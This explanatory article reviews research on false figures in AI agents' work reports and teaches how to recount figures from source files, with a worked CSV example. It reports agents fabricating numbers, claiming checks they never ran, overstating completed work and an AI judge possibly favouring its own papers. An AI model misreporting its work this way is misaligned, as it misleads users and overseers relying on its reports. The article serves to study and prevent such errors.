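# Checking figures against source files before an AI agent reports them

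## What does it mean to count before reporting?

Counting before reporting is a rule for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer and then write an account of what they did. Before including a figure in the report, the agent must compute it from the source file (the data, log or results file that the figure describes).

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which a developer disputed a coding agent's report and the agent then admitted the mistake. In one, a project had six files describing pending tasks. The agent wrote four more and reported "Pending todos: 6 → 14". It listed the directory, which held ten files, only after the developer asked how six had suddenly become fourteen. The wrong total was already in a project file called STATE.md, so the correction had to go through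 a pull request (a proposed change to the shared code) before it reached the developer's copy.

The four new files were real and the agent had done the work, but it reported fourteen files instead of ten. It may have counted the new files twice, since six plus twice four is fourteen, but that is only a guess, and the rule applies whatever the cause. A command that lists a directory and counts the entries runs in a fraction of a second. If the agent had run it before writing the sentence, it would have reported ten.

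"Count before report" is a descriptive name with no known originator, and most related work uses other names, such as provenance, claim verification or faithful reporting. The idea is older than AI agents. In Sweave, which Friedrich Leisch released in 2002, and the later program knitr, an author can put code where a number should go, and the program inserts the computed value each time the author rebuilds the document. Auditors have long traced the figures in a company's accounts back to the invoices and ledgers that should support them.

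### How an agent comes by a number

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. It writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* explains that a model can draw an answer from what it retained in training or from its context, which is the text it has before it, including instructions, the conversation so far and any documents. The context window is the maximum size of that text, which for Anthropic's current flagship models is a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

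A model can't learn from its training data how many files a directory holds after someone added four this morning. If the number isn't in its context either, the model can still write one, because a number is most likely to come after the words "Pending todos".

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with access to tools. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model never runs anything on its own. It writes a structured request, the tool call, which names a tool and supplies its inputs, such as a command to list a directory. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the resulting text, the tool return, to the model's context. The model then continues writing, and the loop repeats until it produces an answer instead of another call.

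In this loop, the model can write a number without calling a tool, and a reader of the finished report cannot tell that number from one a tool returned. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) documents such numbers in a test setup with simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. In one set of experiments, the commercial models finished 469 runs without any tool having run. In 462 of those, the model had written its tool request and its final answer together. The surrounding software gave the final answer priority and ended the run, so the request never executed, and in many cases the answer stated whatever result the model expected. A number produced this way is a fabricated figure, meaning that it came from no file or computation. The models were mostly of the GPT-4o generation and the rates depended heavily on the setup (one model made tool calls in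 61% of runs there and in 93.5% through its native interface), so the results don't show how often current agents do this.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that training on text produces some false but plausible statements even if the text is free of errors. They argue that later training preserves this tendency because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, the model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The right answer is 1, but 2 and 3 are also small whole numbers, so a reader in a hurry would let them pass.

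The tone of an answer is not much help in judging whether a figure is right. In the experiments of *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the models' wrong answers carried no hedge. A model's statement that it did the sum is also weak evidence that it did. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a long-superseded model, for the cosine of a large number. It sometimes claimed to have run a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one when they inspected its internal activity.

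Even when the entries are in its context, a model can count them reliably only up to a point. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave 205 models strings of identical items, with tools switched off. They measured each model's counting capacity, the length up to which it returns the exact count more often than not. The median was 50 items and the best was 627. Claude Fable 5 was almost always exact up to 317 items, and then its accuracy fell sharply over a narrow range of lengths. Past the boundary, many of the wrong answers were round numbers or were off by exactly 100. Letting the models reason at length first made no difference to the median across 77 matched pairs, although it used 224 times as much output in the typical pair.

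Identical items are unusually hard to count because a model has no way to tie a running tally to its place in the string, so fifty isn't necessarily the limit for log lines or table rows. But models also miscount lists of different items. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of seven open-weight models, from 2024 and early 2025, on lists of 3 to 15 items. On lists of common words, their accuracy ranged from about 30% to 89%. One of them, Qwen 2.5-32B, was right on every list of ten but only 5% of the lists of eleven. When the models answered wrongly, a simple statistical readout of their internal state still recovered the true count 85 to 96% of the time. Newer models surely do better on fifteen words, but these failures are hard to predict, and a line of code that counts entries doesn't start making them at any length.

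The problem is worse in long jobs. Anthropic's *Context windows* says that accuracy and recall degrade as the window fills, and it describes making room by replacing earlier conversation with a summary or clearing old tool results. An agent that writes its report at the end of a long session may therefore have only a summary of the figures it read at the start, or no record of them.

### Recounting, rereading and searching

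In practice the rule comes down to three acts, and they catch different mistakes.

Recounting means computing the figure again from the source file with code, instead of recalling or estimating it. This is the remedy for the fourteen todos and for a failure in a test of simulated customer service. *AgentRx* (2026) records that an agent received the shop's list of t-shirts in a tool return and told the customer the wrong number of available shirts. The agent only had to count the list, but models count unreliably, and a program would have avoided the error.

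Rereading the tool return means going back to its actual words before describing them, to avoid reading more into the text than it says. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that ran Biome, a program that checks code for faults, and filtered the output down to one line: "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean". The file count was correct, but the line didn't say that the files were free of faults. A later check found a formatting error, and it turned out that Biome can print the same summary alongside a list of faults. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) describes a similar error with search tools that return at most five results, as their documentation states. An agent that gets five calendar events assumes there are no others, when it should search again with narrower terms.

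Searching the output file means looking for the figure in what the programs saved to disk. A fabricated figure usually won't be there, because no program wrote it. A search can also find material that rereading the context can't. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) examines 720 runs of a deployed agent in which the software around the model shortened 3,827 of 11,189 tool results before the model received them. Within the shortened results, one field got through in 4.7% of 742 calls, while another got through in 99.3%. Rereading a shortened result can't recover a missing field, because the field was never in the agent's context, but a search will find it if the full result is on disk.

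Recounting makes the other two checks nearly redundant for plain counts, but many figures in technical reports are not counts. An error rate, for example, may take hours to compute, and nobody will repeat that work for one sentence. The sensible check is then to find the stored value and read what is next to it.

### Three ways for a figure to be wrong

An agent can do all this properly and still report something false, because "is this figure right?" is really several questions.

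The easiest check is whether the figure matches the source file. For example, if an agent reports fourteen files and the directory contains ten, the figure does not match. Software can make this check without knowing anything about the subject.

It is harder to check whether a figure describes the right thing in the file. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes an agent working through the administration pages of an online shop. The agent opened a report of reviews arranged by product, saw the line "126 records found", mistook this for the total number of reviews and answered 126. A check that only looked for the number on the page would have passed. Research papers written by agents contain the same mistake in a form that is harder to spot. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examines one that gives 0.045 as the error of the proposed method. The agent's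 files do contain that value, but as a standard deviation from a different experiment. A real value reported for the wrong experiment, metric or run is a misattributed figure. To detect one, a person or program has to establish what the value in the file measures, because matching the digits is not enough.

A count can match the source file and still be wrong, because the file itself may be incomplete. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes a research assistant for a digitised historical archive. The archive held 4,772 matching documents for 1920, but the search tool returned at most 20, and its output began "Found 20 document(s)". An agent that counts the entries gets 20, and gets 20 again when it rereads the output. If it then reports that the archive has 20 documents from 1920, it is wrong by 4,752, even though its checks agreed. Jeffries also asked three other models to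 verify false answers about incomplete results like this one, and gave them the tool's text. They accepted the false answer 30 times out of 30. When the text stated how many further documents matched, they rejected it 30 times out of 30.

The 20 reported by the agent in the archive is a source error, meaning that the fault is in the source itself, so a correct recount returns a false figure and more counting doesn't help. One could also call it a misattributed figure, since it is a correct count of what the tool fetched. But the agent had no access to the database or the tool's code, so nothing it had contradicted the 20. The agent in the online shop could have noticed from the report's heading that the rows were products.

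Answering yes to the question about matching does not answer the other two. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that tries to answer the first two together by checking whether a number belongs to the result the paper says it describes. They caution that a pass does not mean the underlying experiment is sound.

The todo case is easier than most because the pending tasks were the files in the directory, so listing the directory was enough to confirm both that ten was the correct count and that it counted the right thing. Most source files are records of something else, such as an experiment, an archive, or a year of sales. An agent can count everything in such a file correctly and still report a wrong figure if the record itself is wrong.

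## How do false figures get into reports written by AI agents?

Most researchers who study false figures in agents' reports assume the source file is correct and look for places where the report differs from it. An agent can introduce these errors in at least six ways: by inventing a value, misreading a tool's output, miscounting, carrying over an old figure, reporting a check it never ran, or stating that something is missing when it is there.

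### Six routes to a false figure

AI agents invent some of the false figures in their reports. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, analysed about 1,000 reports by agents that search the web and write up what they find. One task called for a commentary on three well-known investors, including Duan Yongping, with "authoritative empirical data support". The model Kimi K2 wrote that Duan's family fund had earned an audited annual return of 30.2% between 2003 and 2023. Duan invests privately and detailed figures on his performance are not generally available, so Zhang and colleagues judged that the model had probably made the number up. The model was unlikely to find the data the task called for, which may have encouraged it to invent some. Fabrication of this kind was the most common of the fourteen types of failure they identified.

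Agents also invent results when their experiments fail. In *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), agents carried out machine-learning research from the first idea to the finished paper. When their code failed to run, they still had a results section to write, and they tended to fill it with fabricated or unverified results.

An agent can also call the right tool and get the right answer, but then report it incorrectly. In *ToolHACE*, Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) tested this step alone by giving four small models conversations that already contained the tool return, so the models only had to write the final answer. AI judges found fault with 2,155 of the 9,163 answers. Of the faulty answers, 14.2% (about 3% of all answers) contradicted a value in the tool return, and another 29.8% added material that the tool return did not support. The rest left out something the user needed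 or referred to actions that no available tool could perform. Larger models would probably do better.

Larger models misread documents in subtler ways. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026), an investment practitioner compared memos written by AI agents with the company filings behind them. The practitioner found misattributed figures, caused by mistakes such as swapping two adjacent rows in a table of company forecasts and treating operating cash flow as free cash flow, which is a different measure.

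Miscounting produced the fourteen todos, but some figures that look like counts may not come from counting at all. Zhang and colleagues describe a report on tablet computers that claimed to cover "25+ specific device models", although its specification tables listed only 14. The number probably came from the instructions, which had asked for 25, since nothing in the tables would have led to it.

Old figures get into reports when an agent relies on evidence about an earlier version of the work. In one of the conversations that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent pushed a fix to a live service and reported that it was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it described the old version of the code, which was still running. The new version had not started. An agent can also carry a figure over from a different setting. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that estimated the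 market for carbon contact strips, the parts through which a metro train draws electric current. It assumed six replacements a year, a rate from a 2017 report on high-speed trains. It had also found and cited a 2023 paper on strip wear in the Guangzhou metro, but did not use it for the estimate.

People also carry over outdated figures. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports on 135 scientific papers that nine AI agents wrote, fifteen each. One caption still gives the total as 105, the number seven agents would have produced. One passage still calls GPT-5.6 Sol the only agent to pass an integrity check, although the main results show that three passed. Both errors look like leftovers from a draft written before the researchers added the last two agents.

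Agents sometimes claim to have done checks that they never did. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, one agent wrote a review of research on AI-assisted psychotherapy, with 24 references, and stated that "all references have been cross-verified and meet the specified requirements". But several links were dead or led to entries that did not exist, and some of the real references were review or commentary articles, which the user had excluded.

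A check can also cover less than the agent thinks. Lee and colleagues describe how Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments and then left four of them out of the script that launched the runs. It wrote a second program to confirm that everything had finished, but that program took its list of experiments from the launch script. It reported "41/41" runs complete, which was correct for that list but didn't count the four missing experiments. The agent kept relying on this result in its later reviews.

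Finally, an agent may report that a figure is missing when the source gives it. Luo and colleagues describe a memo on Home Depot by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In three sections, Codex wrote that the company had "not disclosed" its growth in comparable sales, which is roughly growth at stores that were already open a year earlier. The earnings release gave the figure as 0.8%. A program that looks up each of a report's numbers in the source would miss this mistake, because the false statement contains no number. To catch it, someone has to search the source for what the report says is missing.

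### How often it happens

Yang and colleagues give the most detailed account for coding agents. They started with 1,221 complaints about inaccurate reports that earlier researchers had marked in real conversations between developers and agents. They kept only the admitted mistakes, which left 395 claims. For 339 of those, the records were good enough to establish what had gone wrong, and they sorted these into eleven subtypes.

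| Category | Subtype | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Misreported observations | Quantities | 11 |
| | Actions taken | 13 |
| | Outcomes of checks | 21 |
| Misattributed evidence | Wrong source | 3 |
| | Wrong object | 13 |
| | Wrong version | 12 |
| Overstated task success | Work less complete than reported | 110 |
| | Promised behaviour fails under some conditions | 71 |
| | Intermediate result taken as proof that something works | 56 |
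| Faulty technical explanations | Unsupported cause | 25 |
| | Incorrect rule | 17 |

The rows add up to more than 339 because some claims belong to more than one subtype.

Most of these 339 claims don't state a figure. Only 11 (3.2%) misreport a quantity, while 69.3% overstate what the agent achieved. In a typical case, an agent had to replace text boxes with dropdown menus. Some were still text boxes when it reported "All changes are in place", a statement that contains no figure to check.

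The two kinds sometimes overlap. One agent reported "7 locations updated" after adding tooltips (small pop-up explanations) to a web page. One of the seven, a button, had received supporting code but no tooltip. Yang and colleagues reasonably classify this as a misreported action, but the figure was also wrong.

Correct figures can also make false claims more convincing. One agent merged some changes, ran 225 tests, which all passed, and reported "Done". It had pushed the work to the wrong repository, so the pull request it was meant to update had not changed. Another agent tested a plugin in 19 milliseconds against a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that the plugin would start normally. The plugin hung on the next attempt. Rechecking the figures would not have exposed either false claim, because both figures were correct.

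The 3.2% may understate how often coding agents get quantities wrong. A developer will notice when a feature doesn't work, but a wrong total can go unnoticed in a report for months. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method is more likely to count mistakes that someone noticed and the agent admitted.

In a separate random sample of 435 work reports, each checked against the records whether or not anyone had complained, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning a false or unsupported one. Of these, 62 contained one such claim, 43 contained two and 57 contained three or more. The count excludes claims that the records could not settle, so the true share could be higher. The results for this sample are not broken down by type of claim, so the 37% should not be read as the share of reports with a false figure.

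In the cases that Yang and colleagues could trace from start to finish, correcting a false claim took an average of 4.3 further user turns, 35 tool calls and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The median time was 5.6 minutes, but a tenth of the cases took more than 32 minutes, which raised the average. These times don't include the developer's reading and typing between the agent's replies.

The developers also expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% in other conversations. The figure was still 30.71% after Yang and colleagues excluded the messages in which users first raised the problem. Some of that dissatisfaction was probably about the broken software and not the report.

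False figures make up a much larger share of the total when a document consists mostly of figures. Luo and colleagues had four agents each write one memo on each of 30 public companies for each of 12 quarters, producing 1,440 memos. The agents used only the company's official documents for that quarter and were told not to include unsupported figures. Software then split the memos into 77,272 claims and compared each with the same documents. The documents directly contradicted 1.17% to 1.77% of the claims, depending on the agent.

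Of these 1,063 refuted claims across all four agents, 774 were wrong numbers, 155 were wrong growth calculations, and 134 were false statements that the company had not disclosed something. Wrong numbers were the largest group for every agent, from 61% of refuted claims for Codex to 88% for DeepSeek. Codex made 132 of the false statements about disclosure, about a third of all its refuted claims, and the Qwen agent made the other two.

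Fewer than 2% of claims were refuted, but a reader has to rely on the whole memo, and between 36.94% and 41.11% of the memos contained at least one refuted claim. If every claim in a memo had the same independent chance *p* of being wrong, a memo with *n* claims would contain at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For DeepSeek, with about 48 claims per memo and an error rate of 1.17%, this formula gives 43%, close to the 40% that Luo and colleagues observed.

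For Codex, with about 63 claims per memo and an error rate of 1.77%, the same formula gives a 68% chance that a memo contains an error, but only 37% of its memos did, because its errors cluster. Codex memos with any refuted claims had three on average, compared with about one and a half for the other agents. Repetition is one likely reason. An agent that wrongly decides a figure is missing may say so in several sections, as Codex did with Home Depot. The agent with the highest error rate per claim can therefore also produce the most error-free memos.

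When people reviewed 200 of the refuted claims, they agreed with the software on 188, which means few of the recorded errors are false alarms. The number of errors the software missed is much less clear. Luo and colleagues describe a review of claims that the software had marked as correct, but their paper still has placeholders such as "[X1]" where the results should be. The software also left between 5% and 11% of claims unresolved.

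The worst results come from agents that have to produce the numbers themselves. For *Into the Unknown*, scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished ideas for follow-ups to their own papers. Each of the nine agents ran the experiments for each idea on a computer and submitted a paper with its code and logs. The instructions required every number in the paper to trace to a log entry. An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, then checked each submission against a list of integrity requirements, and a paper had to meet all of them to pass.

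Only 21 of the 135 papers passed. GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 4. None of the other six agents' papers passed. The judge found mismatches between the paper and its code in 90 submissions, numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence in 85, and claims of work that the agent had not done in 68.

One study found only two papers that presented hard-coded results (values typed into the program) as if the program had computed them. Most of the unsupported numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined in the papers were misattributed, not invented. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs themselves and found that in 58 of them the agent had been too easily satisfied with its own work. It took a narrow check as proof that a broader requirement was met, or accepted a result despite evidence against it.

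In *MLR-Bench*, Chen and colleagues report fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of cases. This figure comes from a test in which the coding agent Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, carried out experiments for only ten tasks. It counts invalid experiments together with fabricated results, though an experiment can be invalid even when no numbers were made up.

### Why the rates differ so much

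These results range from about 1% to 84%, largely because they measure different things.

| Study | What the percentage is a share of | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Claims in investment memos | 1.2–1.8% refuted |
| Luo and colleagues | Investment memos | 37–41% with a refuted claim |
| Yang and colleagues | Coding agents' work reports | 37% with an unfaithful claim |
| Lee and colleagues | Research papers | 63% with numbers that contradict the evidence |
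| Lee and colleagues | Research papers | 84% failed the integrity check |
| Chen and colleagues | Research tasks | About 80% with fabricated or invalid results |
| Zhang and colleagues | Recorded failures | 19% were fabrication |

The unit matters most when comparing these percentages. The first two rows describe the same memos and errors, yet one percentage is more than twenty times the other. The 19% in the last row is a share of the failures that Zhang and colleagues recorded, so it doesn't mean that 19% of reports contained something invented.

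The tasks also differ in how many chances an agent has to go wrong. Most of the figures needed for an investment memo are already printed in the documents, so the agent has to find them, copy them and do simple arithmetic. In *Into the Unknown*, an agent worked for an average of 14 hours on each paper. It wrote programs, ran many versions of an experiment and then had to remember which result belonged to which version.

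The studies also use different standards for failure. Luo and colleagues count a claim as a failure only if a document directly contradicts it, whereas Yang and colleagues also count claims that go beyond the evidence. Lee and colleagues fail a whole paper if it breaches a single requirement. When they let a paper pass if it met 90% of the requirements, passes rose from 21 to 31, all still from the same three agents.

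The results also depend heavily on which model grades the papers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a model from a different company regrade 30 of the *Into the Unknown* papers, and it passed twice as many as the original judge, GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra had also written 15 of the papers, including more than half of those that passed, which raises the suspicion that it favoured its own work. The second judge ranked the companies behind the agents in the same order, but 30 papers are too few to show whether there was favouritism.

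An AI judge can also be wrong about what exists. Zhang and colleagues print a sample analysis in which Gemini 2.5 Pro evaluated an agent's report on add-ons for Obsidian, a note-taking program. It labeled an official plugin called Obsidian Bases as the agent's invention and two dates in July 2025 as "entirely false future events". But Obsidian did release a plugin of that name in 2025, and both dates had passed when the study came out that December. The judge apparently treated anything missing from its training data as false.

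Newer models seem to make fewer of these mistakes. In *Into the Unknown*, the judge found numbers that contradicted the evidence in 14 of 15 papers by Claude Opus 5 and in 5 of 15 by Claude Opus 5.5. It found them in 3 papers by GPT-5.6 Sol and in none by GPT-6 Astra, though GPT-6 Astra was grading its own work. The 80% in *MLR-Bench* comes from a model of early 2025 and is weak evidence about agents in use now. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite an independent 2025 evaluation that found invented numerical results in papers by the AI Scientist, but this finding is now mainly of historical interest because the AI Scientist dates from 2024 and was among the first systems to write complete research papers.

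The kind of mistake agents make may also be changing. About a third of the failures that Zhang and colleagues recorded in 2025 arose in finding and handling information. *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026), a harder test of nine more recent models, attributes only 12–14% of errors to retrieval. More than 70% came from derivation (working out an answer from the evidence) and calibration (matching confidence to the evidence). The two studies define their categories differently, so the comparison is rough. But if it holds, when agents make a mistake now, they have usually found the right document and gone wrong in using it.

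## How does an agent recount a figure from a file?

A sound recount has six steps. Each prevents a different mistake, so an agent that gets just one step wrong can still report a false figure.

| Step | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| 1. Decide what to count and which cases to include | The figure answers a different question from the reader's |
| 2. Find the original record | The recount repeats an old summary |
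| 3. Parse the file with code | The agent miscounts, or counts matching text that means something else |
| 4. Read everything the tool returned | The agent takes part of a result for all of it |
| 5. Compare the records with an expected number from another source | Missing records go unnoticed |
| 6. Report the figure with the query and the time | Nobody can repeat the count or tell whether it is out of date |

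### One file, five pass rates

Suppose an agent has to report how many tasks an AI system passed. The results are in a CSV file, a plain-text table with commas between the columns. Each record gives a task's name, its status (passed, failed or errored) and some notes. A task is errored if the run broke down before producing a result.

The file has 124 lines. The first is a header, and the rest hold 120 records, three of which take up two lines because their notes contain a line break. Four records are exact copies of passed rows, so the file covers only 116 tasks: 87 passed, 23 failed and 6 errored. Five of the failed tasks have the word "pass" in their notes, as in "did not pass on retry". A separate task list, made before the run, has 118 tasks.

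An agent could get any of these pass rates:

| Calculation | Rate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 96/124 | 77.4% | Lines that contain "pass", out of all lines |
| 91/120 | 75.8% | Passed records, out of all records, with copies counted twice |
| 87/116 | 75.0% | Passed tasks, out of tasks with a record |
| 87/110 | 79.1% | Passed tasks, out of tasks that either passed or failed |
| 87/118 | 73.7% | Passed tasks, out of all tasks on the list |

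The first rate comes from the two quickest commands. `wc -l` counts the lines in a file and returns 124. `grep -c pass` counts the lines that contain "pass" and returns 96, which includes the 91 passed records and five failed ones with "pass" in their notes. The resulting percentage, 96/124, is meaningless because it counts the header and the second halves of three notes as tasks. It looks reasonable only because the errors nearly cancel. Compared with 87/116, the numerator is 9 too high and the denominator is 8 too high, so the rate is off by only 2.4 points.

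A narrower search would help. If the agent looks for "passed" with a comma on either side, it finds the 91 passed records, as long as nobody has typed those characters in a note. A parser is safer, because it applies the rules of the file format. In a CSV file, a line break inside quotation marks is part of the text, so a parser returns 120 records. It also keeps the status and the notes in separate columns, so a word in the notes can't affect the count. In Python, the whole job takes a few lines:

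```python
import csv
from collections import Counter

with open("results.csv", newline="") as f:
    header, *records = csv.reader(f)

tasks = {tuple(r) for r in records}          # drops exact copies
status = Counter(t[1] for t in tasks)
expected = set(open("task_list.txt").read().split())

print(len(records), len(tasks), status)
print(expected - {t[0] for t in tasks})      # tasks with no record
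```

The program prints the number of records (120), the number of different rows (116) and the total for each status, then the names of the two tasks that have no record.

Parsing alone would give 91/120, which counts four tasks twice. The agent must decide separately whether to remove duplicate rows, and this code removes only exact duplicates. If a task appeared once as failed and once as passed, both rows would remain and the agent would need a rule for counting retries.

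The last three rates all use the correct count of 87 but divide it by different totals. Leaving out the errored tasks is fair if, say, the network went down, but it overstates the pass rate if the system itself crashed. Dividing by 118 treats the six errored tasks and the two missing ones as not passed. If all eight had passed, the rate would be 95/118, or 80.5%, so the agent can only tell from the file that the rate is between 73.7% and 80.5%. It can show this uncertainty by reporting that of 118 tasks, 87 passed, 23 failed, 6 errored and 2 have no record.

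### Deciding what to count

Researchers face the same choice when they compare AI agents. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examines the published results of two coding systems, SWE-agent and Agentless, on 500 programming tasks. Both used the same version of GPT-4o. SWE-agent submitted no solution for 50 tasks, and Agentless submitted none for four. Agentless leads by 15.6 percentage points when missing solutions count as failures. Counting only each system's submitted solutions reduces the lead to 13.3 points, because it raises SWE-agent's score more. The code of AgentBench, another test of agents, divides only by the runs that ended without an error, as the 87/110 in the example does.

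An agent may also change its definition from one run to the next. In the blog post *Waved Through*, Voss describes asking ten questions about a 655,146-line log of login attempts on a server. The questions included how many logins had failed, which username appeared most often and which day was the worst.

| Method | Data | Time per run | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts using `awk` and `grep` | Full log | 7.4 seconds | Nothing |
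| Model without tools | A slice that fits in its context | 38–74 seconds | $0.44–1.42 |
| Agent with a command line | Full log | 66–87 seconds | $0.25–0.31 |

The model without tools did well on its slice and exposed two mistakes in Voss's script. The script had reported one address as the source of the most failed logins when two were tied at 35 each. It had also missed a username that began with a space, so it counted 28 usernames instead of 29. However, the model also answered 28 in one run out of five.

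The agent had tools and the full log, but its answers varied. In three runs it counted 1,719, 1,720 and 1,721 different usernames, depending on how it treated an empty username that appears 13 times. Two runs gave 3 January as the busiest day because they counted lines, while the other counted attempts and gave 4 January. The counts differ because the log shortens repeated entries to a line such as "message repeated 6 times", which is one line but six attempts.

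Voss considers each answer correct under the definition its run used. An agent that recounts its own figure could therefore get a different number without miscounting either time. The script returned 1,720 on every run because Voss had already decided what to count. This was one person's test of one log, with eight model runs in total, so it can't establish how often agents change definitions. Before counting anything, the agent should write one sentence defining what counts, for example that a repeated message counts as six attempts and an empty username doesn't count.

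### Finding the original record

An agent should count from the record a program made when it did the work. Notes and summaries go out of date, though they are often easier to find. In the todo case, a recount from STATE.md would have returned the same wrong total of fourteen.

*What My Checks Missed After an AI Agent Deleted 474 Files*, a blog post, mentions a project that had sat untouched for about a month. The project's notes listed fourteen repositories (project folders) that still needed converting. The notes were accurate when the author wrote them, but a fresh check, which took about two minutes, found that some of the fourteen no longer contained anything to convert and that there were new repositories missing from the list.

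Files inside a project can also disagree with the system that the project runs. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a project whose code declared a table with three columns and supplied 30 rows to fill it. The table in the running database had eight columns and 240 rows. The set-up program didn't reveal the difference, because it created the table only if none existed and otherwise reported that everything was ready. An agent that counted the rows in the supplied file would have reported 30. Even a running database can contain misleading data. Another table in the same system held generated rows labelled as instrument readings.

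### Counting with code

Models make counting errors on agents' records as well as on test strings. In one example from *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-32B received the full 150-step history of an agent's actions and miscounted five of the eight types of action. On a set of 20 such histories that fitted in its context, its accuracy on one kind of count fell from 100% with about 14 events to 80% with about 53.

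In TallyMem, a system from Yang, Xue and colleagues, the model writes a short specification of which events to count, and an ordinary program counts them. On 645 questions with known answers, TallyMem was 93.8% accurate, compared with 82.8% for an earlier version. That version already had a crude counter, which worked when a question said "how many times" but often failed when it said "how often". With a correct specification, TallyMem reached 99.2% accuracy on the questions whose events it had recorded.

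On a separate set of questions, TallyMem still made 148 errors, but none came from the counting program. The largest group, 51, came from the specification, mostly because it selected the wrong events. For example, a filter for "drawer 1" also matched "drawer 10". In 26 cases the specification was a defensible reading of the question, but the answer key used a different one. Asking the model for five specifications didn't solve the problem, because it tended to repeat the same choice.

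The drawer error is a pattern-search error, like the 96 in the CSV example. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026), agents worked with a text file that was probably too large for their context. They had instructions to check its size with `wc -l` and to compute counts with commands such as `grep -c` instead of reading the data. These instructions suit a file with one record per line, but on the CSV file the two commands return 124 and 96.

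A pattern search can miss items as well as return too many. Jeon needed a list of every label that a system used for the source of its data, and searched the code for the usual way of writing one. Jeon described the resulting list as exhaustive, but it lacked two labels, one written in a different form in the code and the other stored in a data file. The search had worked correctly, and nothing in its output showed that labels were missing. A single query for every distinct value in the database would have produced the full list. Jeon's rule is that a code search can suggest candidates, but a claim about "all" of something requires listing them from the data itself.

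Printing each match makes a count much easier to check. In *My Agent Reported 12. The Real Number Was 13*, Yeo describes asking an agent to count how often a certain check had fired, and the agent reported 12. Yeo then ran a script that printed every matching record under the same rule, and there were 13. The agent had skipped a record with an irregular format. The final metric was rounded and came out the same with either count, so comparing only that metric would have hidden the mistake. Yeo presents this as one error on one task, and it doesn't show that agents generally can't count.

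Some figures are counts of different values, such as usernames, so the program has to recognise repeats. It can count exactly by keeping a list of the values it has already seen. *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (2026) describes a compact method that estimates the number instead, though an exact count is just as easy for a few thousand names. The method's average error was 1.6% in a test with a million records. An error of that size would be about 28 on 1,720 usernames, so an agent that uses such a method should say that the figure is an estimate.

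### Reading the whole return

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes how the software around a model can save a long tool return to a file instead of shortening it, then send the model a preview and the file's location. This only helps if the agent opens the file.

Agents don't always request the rest of a result that is too long to return at once. In *Agents Don't Paginate*, Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026) studied the logs of software that connects coding agents to services such as project trackers. They found no case in which an agent requested the second part of such a result. They studied only one deployment and could not confirm the finding in logs from elsewhere.

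*TurnCost* (2026) reports on 56,164 tool returns, of which 518 carried a marker showing that the text had been cut. The agent narrowed its search on the next step 76.9% of the time when the marker came with advice, such as to narrow the search, and 44.0% of the time when the marker appeared alone. Narrowing a search helps find one file, but it can make a count wrong, because a count needs every record that fits the original rule. An agent that has received the first 50 of several hundred results should have the program return the total, or count the entries in the saved file.

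An empty result deserves particular suspicion because it leaves nothing to inspect. *"Not found" is not "does not exist"*, another blog post, describes an agent that had to verify whether an event had taken place. It searched a chat workspace, got no results and wrongly told its user that the event had never happened. One of its queries had put a person's display name in a field that required an ID, and the chat service returned nothing instead of an error. Another query had returned so much text that the software saved it to a file, which the agent never opened. This is also a single case, but either mistake could lead an agent to report a count of zero when the true count is higher.

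The agent had run a test search to check that the tool worked, but the test passed because it didn't use the faulty filter. A useful test, called a positive control, uses the same filters as the real search to look for something known to exist. In the CSV example, `grep -c Errored` returns 0 because the command is case-sensitive and the file uses "errored". If the agent already knows of one task that errored, it can check whether its search finds that row. The search doesn't find it, so the zero isn't evidence that no tasks errored. TallyMem takes a similar precaution and discards a count that matches no events, on the grounds that the specification is probably wrong.

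Search tools can also skip some files by default. According to the post, ripgrep, a common tool for searching folders, skips hidden files, binary files and files excluded by the project's ignore rules. An agent that reports "no matches in the project" may have searched only part of it.

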